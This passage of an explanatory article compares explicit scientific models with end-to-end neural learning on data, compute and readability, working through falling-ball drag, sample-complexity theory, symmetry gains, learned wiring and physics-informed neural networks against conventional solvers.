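# When explicit scientific models are more efficient than end-to-end learning, and what this means for interpretable AI

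## What explicit modelling, end-to-end learning and efficiency mean

An explicit model is one whose parts, and the relations between them, are equations, rules or code with stated meanings. Newton's laws and a spreadsheet of a company's cash flow are both explicit models. In end-to-end learning, one flexible model, nowadays almost always a neural network, learns the whole mapping from raw input to output from examples, and people specify little of what happens in between. Which approach is more efficient (needs less data, computation and human effort) depends on the problem. AI safety researchers care about the answer because they want capable systems to be legible, meaning that a trained person can read them well enough to predict, check and correct what they do. If legible models were also efficient, competition would not push developers towards opaque ones.

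### A falling ball

Suppose someone drops a ball from a bridge and wants to predict its height at each later moment. The explicit route starts from Newton's second law with two forces, gravity and air drag. Counting height and velocity $v$ as positive upwards, the ball's acceleration as it falls is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -g + \frac{\rho A C_D}{2m}\,v^2$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $\rho$ the density of the air, $A$ the ball's cross-section and $m$ its mass. Anyone can look up or measure those four. That leaves one number to fit, the drag coefficient $C_D$, which depends on the ball's shape and surface. A computer then takes the starting height and velocity, works out the acceleration, moves both forward by a small time step, and repeats until the ball lands.

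End-to-end learning needs no knowledge of drag. It uses many recorded falls to adjust the network's weights until the output matches the next recorded position. The network may have millions of weights, and no single one represents gravity.

de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, worked with real drops: 11 balls, each dropped twice from a bridge in Vancouver about 35 metres up, filmed on a hand-held iPad, with roughly 49 height measurements per fall. For ten of the balls they fitted four models of increasing complexity to one drop and predicted the ball's height 2.8 seconds into the other. Constant acceleration alone did badly. A drag term proportional to velocity cut the error a good deal, a further $v^2$ term brought no clear gain, and a loose model with many extra terms did slightly worse. The loose model had fitted the recorded seconds well, but when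 the researchers ran the golf ball's version out to 15 seconds it diverged to minus infinity.

The simple models also had faults. Their constant term should have been close to 9.8 metres per second squared for every ball, but it ranged from 6.7 to 9.8, and the fitted drag made the baseball and the basketballs fall faster. A reader can spot the drag error from the sign of one coefficient, and making such errors easy to see is much of the benefit of legibility. The textbook equation above is not quite right either, because a sphere's drag coefficient changes with speed and drops steeply once the flow around it turns turbulent. This kind of error, which comes from wrong structure and which more data will not remove, is called misspecification.

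Learned models of falling objects usually have a harder task than the equation, since a video generator has to draw the ball as well as move it. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) measured the gravity implied by balls falling in a video generator's output and found an average of 1.81 metres per second squared. An adapter (a small set of extra weights) trained on only 100 examples raised this to 6.43. It also improved the relative timing of two balls, although its training included no two-ball examples. *PISA Experiments* (2025) gave a video model further training on dropped objects and concluded that it may still struggle to learn a general law covering heights and depths outside the training range. These results are not a fair comparison with the equation, but they illustrate how a learned model can produce plausible falls without containing the right constant.

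### The range between equation and network

End-to-end learning replaced pipelines of separate modules. Before 2018, a language-processing system typically passed text through modules that split sentences, reduced words to their dictionary forms, tagged parts of speech and parsed the grammar. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes how a single network now takes nearly raw input and is trained by a signal that passes back from the output all the way to the input. This saves researchers a great deal of time and, at sufficient scale, performs better because all the layers adjust together. The paper also describes the loss of modularity as an obstacle to interpretability. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) notes that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, can stall in local optima or converge slowly on badly conditioned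 problems.

Even an end-to-end network has built-in assumptions. The design of a convolutional network, for many years the standard choice for images, relies on the assumption that the same local pattern can appear anywhere in the picture. Any assumption that makes a learner prefer some solutions before it sees data is an inductive bias. Every learner needs one, because finite data cannot determine what happens at inputs nobody has observed. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) says the choice is which bias to have and how explicitly to encode it.

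*Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) describes a colour scale that engineers use for models of machines built from measurements. It runs from "snow-white" models, in which physics supplies every equation and constant, to "pit-black" ones, which are flexible functions with no physics in them. The ball with an unknown drag coefficient is "off-white" because the equation is known but a constant is not. The grey models in between can take very little work to build, because they can use a single fact from physics without a full theory of the system. In one of the paper's examples, an electric heater warms a tank of water, and any linear model from voltage to temperature fails. A linear model may work if the voltage is squared first, because the temperature depends on the heater's power, which is proportional to the square of the voltage.

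The main forms look like this for the falling ball:

| Form | What people fix in advance | What the data settle | Falling-ball version | Readable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equation | The whole law | A few constants | Newton's law with a fitted $C_D$ | Yes |
| Built-in symmetry | A property every answer must have | Everything else | A network whose output cannot depend on which bridge the ball falls from | Usually not |
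| Hybrid model | Some of the terms | The missing terms | Gravity as an equation, drag from a small network | In part |
| Discovered formula | A list of permitted symbols | The formula and its constants | A search for height as a function of time | If it is short |
| Program | A programming language | The rules and their order | A script with one rule for falling and another for bouncing | If it is short |
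| End-to-end network | The architecture and little more | Nearly everything | A network from past video frames to future ones | No |

The boundary between explicit modelling and end-to-end learning is not sharp. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that conservation laws, symmetries and differential equations can enter a network through its architecture, through the loss function that training minimises, or through a simulator placed inside the training loop. To discover formulas from the same bridge data, *Symbolic Physics Learner* (2022) ran a tree search over expressions made of arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and hyperbolic cosines. Its formulas gave the best predictions for 9 of the 11 balls. Programs have the longest history in AI, with mixed results. In the late 1960s, a system called SHRDLU answered questions about blocks on a table using a hand-written model of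 them, but Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that such models could not scale up to more realistic settings.

### Constrained and readable are different properties

The second and last columns of the table are easy to confuse. Structure that people build into a model constrains it by ruling out some answers before any data arrive, but this does not necessarily give people structure they can read out to explain the model. For example, a network's architecture can guarantee that the predicted forces on a molecule rotate when the molecule does. This guarantee is useful, but it does not make the network's weights any easier to interpret.

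A model can predict planetary orbits accurately without producing forces that follow Newton's law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the network design behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect score). The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force, and searched for a formula that would reproduce its answers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which depends on one of the two masses and not on distance. The same search returned Newton's law every time when they ran it on a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

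Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to missing inductive biases. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs to teach the network to recover from its own errors, and limited its input to two past positions, which is all that Newtonian mechanics needs when the time steps are short. With those changes, a linear readout of the network's internal activity matched the true force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, compared with roughly 0.9 when the network received 100 past positions. With 100 positions, the internal activity encoded the geometry of the ellipse instead, and the predictions were more accurate because fitting a curve through many points averages out noise. Liu and colleagues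 speculate that the more Newtonian, two-position network would do better on situations unlike the training data.

Three well-chosen constraints led the network to represent force internally, but they did not make the network legible. It "knows" force, in the researchers' wording, but does not output Newton's equations. The researchers could read force off the network only because they already knew from Newton's theory to look for it.

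The reverse case is the discovered formula, where people constrain little beyond the alphabet of symbols and can still get something they can read. But an explicit formula isn't always easy to understand. The formula with the nested cosines is short but explains nothing, and a polynomial with four hundred terms would be too long to follow. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) defines interpretation as translating what a machine has learned into language that people understand. It also reports an ongoing dispute over the term, including objections to the common assumption that linear models are inherently interpretable and deep networks are not. Legibility, meaning whether a reader can predict, check and correct a model, is a narrower test that depends on the reader and the model's length as well as its form.

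### The parts of efficiency

To call a method efficient means little until one says which resource it saves. At least five matter here.

The first resource is samples. In the bridge drops, a few dozen measurements are very informative because so little remains to estimate. Training compute is the computation used to fit a model. Vafa and colleagues trained on 20 billion tokens (the units into which they cut the orbits) for 25 passes on eight H100 processors, whereas any laptop can easily fit one drag coefficient. Search compute is the computation used to find the form of a model, which can be very large unless the equation is already known. de Silva and colleagues gave their algorithm only the ten polynomial terms in height and velocity up to the third degree, and they warn that fitting becomes numerically unstable as more terms are added. Prediction compute is needed every time anyone uses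 the model. The last resource, human labour, rarely appears in benchmark tables. Schoukens and Ljung call building first-principles models time-consuming and laborious, and end-to-end training saves that labour.

In molecular simulation, the most efficient method depends on whether one is trying to save training data, computation or expert effort. Computing the forces between atoms from quantum mechanics, a highly explicit theory, needs no training data, but each calculation is slow. Classical force fields replace these calculations with hand-written formulas. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reports that these formulas require substantial expertise to tailor to each kind of chemistry. A neural network can imitate the quantum calculation across many chemistries with far less tailoring, but it must first be trained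 on the results of quantum calculations, and running these is typically the most computationally demanding step in its development. Networks with rotational symmetry built in tend to need less data but more computation than those without it.

How often people will use the model matters as well. Let $F$ be everything spent before the first prediction and $c$ the cost of each one. A network with a higher $F$ and a lower $c$ than an explicit simulator becomes the cheaper choice after

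$$n = \frac{F_{\text{network}} - F_{\text{simulator}}}{c_{\text{simulator}} - c_{\text{network}}}$$

predictions. For a single bridge that number may never arrive, while a weather service or a drug company could pass it quickly. If the equation is also the cheaper of the two to run, as with the falling ball, the network never catches up on cost.

The amount of data can also reverse a ranking of methods. Error often falls roughly as a power of the number of training samples, $N^{-\alpha}$, and the scaling exponent $\alpha$ differs between methods. A method with lower error than another at a thousand samples may have higher error at a billion if its exponent is smaller.

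### The Bitter Lesson and the reply to it

That last possibility is close to the centre of the best-known argument against building knowledge into AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He argued that researchers tend to work as if computing power were fixed, which would make human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system, but computation keeps getting cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps at first, then progress levels off, and eventually systems that use search and learning on a larger scale do better. Sutton's cases are chess, where deep search beat Kasparov in 1997; Go, some 20 years later; speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract; and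 computer vision.

Sutton lists symmetries, along with space and objects, among the things that researchers should not build in. But he acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", which are built-in symmetries. He also grants that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they compete for researchers' time.

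The reply from the physical sciences is that the methods that lost in Sutton's examples were mostly based on theories of how people think or perceive, and physics is a different kind of knowledge. Creed and colleagues trace this view to a 2025 essay, "The Bittersweet Lesson", and related arguments, and summarise it as the claim that symmetries, conservation laws, sparsity and locality are "not heuristics but truths about the world". Deeper search can beat a chess player's feel for a strong position, because that feel is a rule of thumb, but no search will find an isolated molecule whose energy changes when it is rotated.

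The reply is stronger on correctness than on efficiency. A true constraint may still not be worth building in if it slows the computation, or if a network could easily learn the same regularity from data. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that force-field models without built-in rotational symmetry are often competitive with those that have it. Constraints also vary in how true they are. Rotational symmetry is about as secure as physical knowledge gets, a constant drag coefficient is a convenient simplification, and much of what scientists would like to build into a model lies somewhere between the two. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* points out that a method that enforces a symmetry perfectly cannot discover physics that violates it, which is a further risk when the aim is to find departures from known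 theory.

Sutton's argument is also much more about constraining models than about whether people can read them. He recommends building in methods of discovery and letting the machine make the discoveries. A program that searches through millions of formulas and returns a short one fits that advice rather well, and a physicist can check the result. This doesn't settle whether such searches can keep pace with networks as problems grow, or resolve the dispute over symmetries. Creed and colleagues, reviewing one of the fields with the most evidence, still list as an open question whether physically informed biases remain an advantage at extreme scale.

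## Why correct structure reduces the data needed

Whether built-in knowledge keeps its advantage at large scale depends on which part of a model's error it reduces. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, split a trained model's error on new data into four parts:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}} \approx \mathcal{E}_{\text{noise}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{approximation}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{estimation}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

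Noise is what no model can predict, such as the jitter of a hand-held camera filming a falling ball. Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best model that the chosen form allows. When an explicit model has the wrong form, this gap is its misspecification. Estimation error arises because a finite, noisy sample rarely identifies the best model, so training selects a slightly different one. Optimisation error remains when training stops before reaching the best fit to the sample. Bottou and Bousquet added optimisation error to the theory in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* because how well large-scale learning works also depends on how much computation the training algorithm needs.

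Structure lowers estimation error by ruling out candidates, which leaves fewer wrong ones that could fit the data best because of noise. If it also rules out the truth, it raises approximation error. It can raise or lower optimisation error, and it does not reduce noise. According to Lavie and colleagues, scarce data mainly increase estimation error, a small model increases approximation error, and a small computing budget increases optimisation error. Structure should therefore help most where data are the scarce resource.

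### Two learning rates

When a model has the correct form and is linear in its $d$ unknown parameters, least squares with fixed inputs has an excess error (the error beyond the noise) of $\sigma^2 d/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $n$ is the number of measurements (Bach, 2020, *Learning theory from first principles*). The noise spreads evenly over $n$ independent directions, and a model with $d$ parameters can fit only $d of them. It therefore picks up $d\sigma^2$ of noise in total, or $\sigma^2 d/n$ per measurement. *Suboptimality of Constrained Least Squares and Improvements via Non-Linear Predictors* (2020) quotes a bound of the same order for random Gaussian inputs, provided that $n$ is at least $2d$. For one unknown drag coefficient and about 49 measurements in each bridge drop, the formula gives an excess error of roughly a fiftieth of the noise variance.

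A flexible learner assumes much less, perhaps only that the function is smooth. Imagine cutting the space of $k$ inputs into small cubes of side $h$ and fitting a flat surface in each. If the function's second derivatives are bounded, a flat piece misses the truth by about $h^2$, which makes a squared error of about $h^4$. There are about $h^{-k}$ cubes, each with its own parameters, so by the rule above the estimation error is about $h^{-k}/n$. Shrinking the cubes lowers the first error and raises the second. The best compromise makes the two roughly equal, at $h = n^{-1/(4+k)}$, and the error is then about

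$$n^{-4/(4+k)}$$

In 1982, the statistician Charles Stone derived a general rate at which prediction error falls as data grows. For a function of $k$ inputs with smoothness $\beta$, the error after $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+k)}$. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026) quote this rate in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*. With ten inputs and $\beta = 2$, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data, while a correct model with a fixed number of parameters needs only twice as much.

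A neural network can have far more parameters than it effectively uses, so putting its full parameter count into $d/n$ doesn't show that it needs millions of samples to learn anything. Lavie and colleagues illustrate this with a polynomial fit. As they add parameters, the error on new data falls, climbs to a peak when there are as many parameters as samples, and then falls again. Past the peak, many polynomials fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent finds the one with the smallest coefficients. In their set-up, this solution favours low-degree polynomials and uses high-degree ones mainly to fit leftover noise.

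### Where the curves cross

We can compare the two rates by setting all the constants to 1. The explicit model has $d = 3$ parameters and a misspecification error of 0.05, and the flexible model has to learn a smooth function of $k = 10$ inputs.

| Samples | Explicit, correct form: $3/n$ | Explicit, misspecified: $0.05 + 3/n$ | Flexible: $n^{-4/14}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.080 | 0.268 |
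| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.053 | 0.139 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.050 | 0.072 |
| 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.050 | 0.019 |

The misspecified model has lower error between six and about 36,000 samples. At the upper crossing, $3/n$ is negligible, so the crossing is close to $\delta^{-(4+k)/4}$, where $\delta$ is the misspecification error. Halving $\delta$ to 0.025 moves the crossing to about 400,000 samples, while doubling the number of parameters to six moves it by less than 1%. In this range, improving the model's form therefore extends its advantage far more than reducing its number of parameters.

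The number of inputs matters even more. With the original misspecification, the flexible model needs about 270 samples to outperform the explicit model permanently when there are four inputs, and 64 million when there are twenty.

These figures illustrate the shape of the trade-off and are not forecasts. Real problems have constants other than 1, and Stone's rate applies to the hardest smooth functions, while many real functions are easier to learn. The relevant $k$ is also the number of directions in which the data vary, which for photographs is far smaller than the number of pixels. Measured scaling exponents for networks differ between tasks for reasons like these.

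### Symmetry leaves fewer distinct cases

A symmetry makes many inputs equivalent, so an example of one teaches the learner about all of them. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated how much data this saves. Their theorem covers kernel ridge regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples and penalises rough functions. It assumes that the inputs lie on a smooth space $M$ of finite extent, that the noise has bounded variance, and that the true function is exactly unchanged by every transformation in a group $G$. The excess error is then at most proportional to

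$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(M/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+k/2)}$$

Here $M/G$ is the space that remains after merging all equivalent inputs into single points, and $k$ is its dimension. $s$ is the number of derivatives the function has, which the theorem requires to exceed $k/2$. The worked example, with two derivatives and ten inputs, does not meet this condition. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

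A finite symmetry group $G$ divides the volume by the number of its transformations, $|G|$, so learning needs only $1/|G|$ as many samples. For an image of $m$ by $m$ pixels whose label does not change when the image shifts, the factor is $m^2$. For a set of ten items whose order is irrelevant, it is $10!$, or about 3.6 million. Continuous symmetries also reduce the dimension. The positions of a water molecule's three atoms take nine coordinates, but the energy does not depend on the molecule's position or orientation, so it can be learned from three numbers, the two bond lengths and the angle between them.

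*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) found that for finite groups the gain grows with the sample size and approaches the full factor of $|G|$ only asymptotically. The gain is smaller at first because a learner with little data can fit only simple functions. For example, a linear function of ten numbers has 11 coefficients, and requiring it to ignore the order of the numbers leaves two, a constant and a multiplier for the sum. The saving at this stage is a factor of about five, compared with the full factor of 3.6 million, the number of ways to order ten numbers.

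The symmetry must also hold for the task. For example, a classifier that ignores rotation cannot tell a 6 from a 9. If the symmetry holds, people can impose it on any existing predictor by averaging its outputs over all transformed copies of an input. Lavie and colleagues note that for convex loss functions, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions. Averaging over every ordering of the ten-item set would take 3.6 million evaluations per prediction, which is one reason researchers prefer to build symmetries into the architecture.

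### A known equation leaves fewer candidate functions

A differential equation reduces the data needed by ruling out every function that doesn't satisfy it. For example, every solution of the damped oscillator equation $f'' + f' + f = 0$ is a combination $a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2$ of two known curves, a decaying cosine and a decaying sine. Someone who assumes the equation holds therefore only has to estimate $a_1$ and $a_2$, rather than an unknown curve.

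Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, extended this reasoning to equations that may be only roughly true. Their learner minimises the misfit to the data plus two penalties. One, with weight $\lambda$, discourages roughness. The other, with weight $\mu$, discourages violations of the equation $\mathcal{D}(f) = 0$. They assume that $\mathcal{D}$ is linear, that the true function $f^\star$ has more than $k/2$ derivatives, that the density of the inputs is bounded and that extreme noise is rare. Leaving out constants, logarithms and one minor noise term, they prove that the expected error is at most

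$$\lambda\,\|f^\star\|^2 + \mu\,\|\mathcal{D}(f^\star)\|^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 N(\lambda,\mu)}{n}$$

The last term is the $d/n$ rule again, with an "effective dimension" $N$ in place of the parameter count. $N$ is roughly the number of independent functions the penalties leave free. A heavier weight on the equation shrinks $N$, while the middle term grows with the equation's error.

With suitable weights, the learner converges at least as fast as it would without the equation, up to logarithmic factors. Doumèche and colleagues prove a faster rate in only one very simple case, a function of one input with the equation $f' = 0$, which says that the function is constant. If the equation is true, the error falls as $1/n$ instead of $n^{-2/3}$, again up to logarithmic factors. If it is slightly false, the guaranteed rate returns to $n^{-2/3}$, and the equation only makes the constant in front smaller.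 The best $\mu$ depends on how wrong the equation is, which nobody knows in advance, so people would have to tune it on held-out data.

For richer equations, the evidence is numerical. In *Physics-informed kernel learning*, Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024) ran the penalised learner on the damped oscillator and measured an error falling as $n^{-1.1}$. Ordinary least squares, given the two solution curves, achieved the same rate. They then tested the heat equation on a target with a larger part that obeys it and a smaller part that does not. A learner tied rigidly to the equation beat a purely data-driven one up to about 100 samples, then stopped improving while the data-driven one continued to improve. A third learner, whose weight on the equation was proportional to $1/n$, stayed ahead of the data-driven one throughout. The crossover in the worked example thus occurs partly because the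 structure is either imposed fully or not used at all.

The same paper includes an example in which optimisation error kept networks from using correct knowledge. It quotes results for physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which are trained with an added penalty for breaking a known equation. For a wave carried along at high speed, ordinary gradient descent left relative errors of 75% to 96%. A gradual training schedule cut these to between 1% and 5% with the same equation.

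### What the theorems leave out

The bounds in these theorems depend on the set of functions the learner chooses from, not on whether a person can read the model, and people can write the same set in many ways. If someone replaces the three meaningful parameters of a correct linear model with three arbitrary mixtures of them, least squares makes exactly the same predictions, with the same $d/n$ error, but the individual parameters no longer mean anything. The learners in both kernel theorems are also hard to read, because they are weighted sums over every training example. Doumèche and colleagues remark that their numerical version is easier to interpret than a PINN because it consists of low-frequency waves, but the error bound does not depend on interpretability.

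Readable models can also need a lot of data. In a rulebook with one plain-English entry for every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs, anyone can read each entry, but there are 1,024 to fill in. Readability helps indirectly, because people can deliberately impose only the structure they can state. There are also far fewer short models than long ones, so restricting a search to short models leaves fewer candidates.

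### Structure that a network finds for itself

If the saving comes from the set of candidates, people may not need to supply the structure. Zhou and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on functions built from smaller two-input functions. In earlier theory, the number of inputs to each piece determines how fast error on such functions falls with more data. In the worked example, replacing $k = 10$ with 2 would cut the flexible model's error at 10,000 samples from 0.072 to about 0.002. But that theory assumes near-perfect optimisation, so Zhou and colleagues asked whether ordinary gradient training could get the benefit when nobody specifies which inputs belong together.

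The Learned Wiring (LeWi) method gives each neuron a position in a three-dimensional space and connects neurons in adjacent layers only if they lie within a fixed distance of each other. Training adjusts the positions along with the weights. Two connected neurons move closer if a stronger connection would reduce the error, and apart if a weaker one would. The benchmark gives the learner between 512 and 32,768 examples but not the structure of each target function. The baselines are an ordinary dense network and seven alternatives, including penalties on the weights, methods that prune connections, and a brain-inspired training scheme that favours short connections.

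The table gives the average error over the learning curve for targets with eight inputs, on a scale where always guessing the mean scores 1.

| Hidden structure | Dense network | LeWi | Network given the true wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate pairs of inputs | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Pairs with shared intermediate results | 0.271 | 0.179 | 0.044 |
| Tree with three levels of functions | 0.633 | 0.508 | 0.388 |
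| One function of all eight inputs | 0.066 | 0.085 | not applicable |

On the first three rows, LeWi also beat every other method that had no access to the wiring. On 32 randomly drawn structures, its error was lower than the dense network's every time, and its average error was 27% lower. LeWi lost on the last row, where its underlying assumption is wrong because there are no small pieces to find. When 24 irrelevant inputs were added, it won there too, perhaps because it can disconnect them.

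The researchers then tested LeWi on 17 simulated control, navigation and manipulation tasks, in which a model predicts how an environment's state will change after each action. LeWi beat the dense network on 16 of them. Against seven baselines it won 99 of 119 comparisons, tied 6 and lost 14, and most of the ties and losses came from manipulation tasks and from bodies with many coupled joints. The networks were small, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, so the results are little evidence of how LeWi would perform in large models. LeWi also doesn't save computation, since it took 2% to 32% longer to run than the dense network on the benchmark.

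LeWi's wiring is easier to inspect than a dense network's, and it partly matched the true structure. But the researchers labeled the groups of neurons using the true intermediate values, which someone studying an unknown system would not have. A wiring diagram also shows which variables interact, but not the formula relating them.

### When the theory favours structure

The crossing point $\delta^{-(4+k)/4}$ reflects three of the conditions under which explicit structure should save data: samples are scarce relative to the crossing point, the function depends on many inputs in a way that smoothness alone does not simplify, and the misspecification $\delta$ is small compared with the accuracy people need. If the model has no misspecification, it keeps its advantage at every sample size.

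The formula assumes the structure is known, so the fourth condition is that a person or an algorithm can find it. Choosing among $M$ candidate structures typically adds an estimation error of only about $\log(M)/n$. There are 2,027,025 ways to divide sixteen inputs into pairs, and the natural logarithm of that number is 14.5, so picking the right division takes about as much data as estimating 15 more parameters. Trying every division would take two million separate fits, and the pairing is only the first layer of a structure. The gap between LeWi and the networks given the true wiring suggests that gradient training is still a rather poor substitute for that search.

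## Physical equations in the training loss

Gradient training can struggle even when the equation is already known. Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), whose training loss penalizes violations of a known equation, have this problem. *Experience report of physics-informed neural networks in fluid simulations* (Chuang and Barba, 2022) traces the idea to 1994 and the name to a 2019 paper by Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis. Much of the appeal of PINNs is convenience. The same short program can handle very different equations, needs no grid, and can use measurements wherever they exist.

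### A PINN for a cooling rod

Take a metal rod of length 1 whose two ends stay at temperature zero. The temperature $u$ at position $x$ and time $t$ follows the one-dimensional heat equation

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \kappa\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how quickly heat spreads through the metal. The second derivative is negative where a point is hotter than its surroundings, so hot spots cool and cold spots warm up. Suppose the rod starts with the temperature $\sin(\pi x)$, which is highest in the middle.

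The network takes a position $x$ and a time $t$ and outputs the temperature there, $u_\theta(x,t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The network is thus a candidate solution, though its outputs are meaningless before training.

To test the candidate, the computer picks random points in space and time, called collocation points. Nobody needs to know the true temperature there. Automatic differentiation, the chain-rule procedure that neural-network software already uses for training, gives the derivatives of the network's output with respect to $x$ and $t$. Combining them gives the residual

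$$r = \frac{\partial u_\theta}{\partial t} - \kappa\,\frac{\partial^2 u_\theta}{\partial x^2}$$

which is zero wherever the candidate obeys the heat equation. The loss adds up four averages:

$$L = \lambda_f\,\overline{r^2} + \lambda_b\,\overline{u_\theta(0,t)^2 + u_\theta(1,t)^2} + \lambda_0\,\overline{\big(u_\theta(x,0) - \sin \pi x\big)^2} + \lambda_d\,\overline{\big(u_\theta(x_j,t_j) - y_j\big)^2}$$

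In order, these terms penalise breaking the equation, wrong temperatures at the ends, a wrong starting temperature, and disagreement with thermometer readings $y_j$, if there are any. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total. Many researchers start with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, and finish with L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss.

Without the starting term or the equation term, a wrong answer could have zero loss. A rod that stays at zero everywhere satisfies the equation and the end conditions, so only the starting term rules it out. The function $e^{-ct}\sin(\pi x)$ meets the starting and end conditions for any cooling rate $c$, so only the equation term can determine the rate. Its residual is $(\kappa\pi^2 - c)\,e^{-ct}\sin(\pi x)$, which is zero everywhere only at the correct rate, $c = \kappa\pi^2$.

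The four $\lambda$s set the trade-offs between the errors, and choosing them can take trial and error. In *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks Beat the Finite Element Method?*, Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues (2023) had to multiply the starting term by 1,000 for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates into two phases. They also trained on that term alone for the first 7,000 passes. Whatever the weights, the constraint is soft, meaning the equation holds only approximately, because training almost never brings the loss to exactly zero.

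Researchers have since developed many variants. Some divide the region among several networks, some use an averaged "weak" form of the equation that allows less smooth solutions, and some use Bayesian neural networks to handle noisy data. A similar penalty can push a network toward satisfying a symmetry.

### Forward and inverse problems

If people know $\kappa$ and want the temperatures, they have a forward problem, and the PINN needs no thermometer readings. If they have readings and want $\kappa$, they have an inverse problem, and the PINN trains $\kappa$ along with its weights. In the rod example, the readings determine the cooling rate $c$, and the equation term pushes $\kappa$ towards $c/\pi^2$.

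The conventional way to solve an inverse problem is to guess $\kappa$, simulate the rod, compare the result with the readings, improve the guess and repeat. Each guess requires at least one full simulation. A PINN avoids this loop by fitting the temperatures and $\kappa$ together. Advocates of PINNs have long seen inverse problems as their most promising use.

### Where training gets stuck

*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) reports the PINN errors of up to 96% on the fast-moving wave. The equation, $\partial u/\partial t + \beta\,\partial u/\partial x = 0$, moves a sine wave sideways at speed $\beta$ without changing its shape, and the exact solution is a short formula. The researchers tried a wide range of learning rates and averaged at least ten runs. The error was 0.8% at $\beta = 1$ and 1.1% at $\beta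 = 10$, and the large errors appeared at $\beta = 20$.

The network was large enough to give a good answer, but the optimiser had failed to find the right weights. In the gradual schedule, the researchers removed most of the error with the same network by first training it on a slow wave, then reusing its weights as the starting point for slightly faster ones. Plots of the loss around the trained weights were smooth at $\beta = 1$ and increasingly irregular at higher speeds. Reducing $\lambda_f$ made the loss smoother, but the resulting solutions no longer obeyed the equation.

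Krishnapriyan and colleagues also tried fitting one short slice of time at a time, using the end of each slice as the starting condition for the next. On an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, this cut the error from 94% to about 2%. Most conventional solvers already step through time this way, so part of the improvement came from restoring a standard feature that the original PINN lacked.

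### Forward problems against conventional solvers

Chuang and Barba tested a PINN on the two-dimensional Taylor–Green vortex, a regular pattern of whirls that slowly dies away and has an exact solution. The PINN needed about 32 hours of training to match the accuracy that their finite-difference solver, which works on a grid of points, reached in less than 20 seconds. The PINN took more than 5,000 times as long, even though it ran on A100 graphics processors and the solver ran on a single graphics card from 2013. Training on eight A100s instead of one, with more collocation points, did not converge faster.

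Chuang and Barba give two reasons for the gap. First, a conventional solver converts the equation into a system of algebraic equations and solves that system, whereas a PINN only searches for weights that make the equation's residual small, and it may stop at a local minimum. Second, automatic differentiation takes a lot of computation. A first derivative requires a backward pass through the network, a second derivative requires another pass through a calculation that now includes the first pass, and updating the weights requires a third.

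The PINN failed outright on their other test, flow past a cylinder. Real flow at the speed they chose sheds vortices alternately from either side of the cylinder. After 64 hours on eight A100s, the PINN still predicted a steady flow without vortices. Its drag coefficient was 0.95, while the conventional solver gave 1.38 after 1.7 hours. Chuang and Barba did not tune the network systematically, and they warn that other settings might give better results. They also point out that one trained PINN could in principle cover many flow conditions, an advantage that a test on a single flow cannot show.

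Grossmann and colleagues tested more equations. Their baseline was the finite element method, which divides the region into small cells, assumes a simple shape for the solution in each, and solves for all the cells together. They ran the finite element method on a CPU and the PINNs on a GPU, and tried several mesh sizes and network sizes.

| Equation | Time to train the PINN, relative to solving with finite elements | More accurate | Faster at giving values at new points |
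|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 1D | 100 to 1,000 times longer | Finite elements | Finite elements |
| Poisson, 2D | 10 to 1,000 times longer | Finite elements | PINN |
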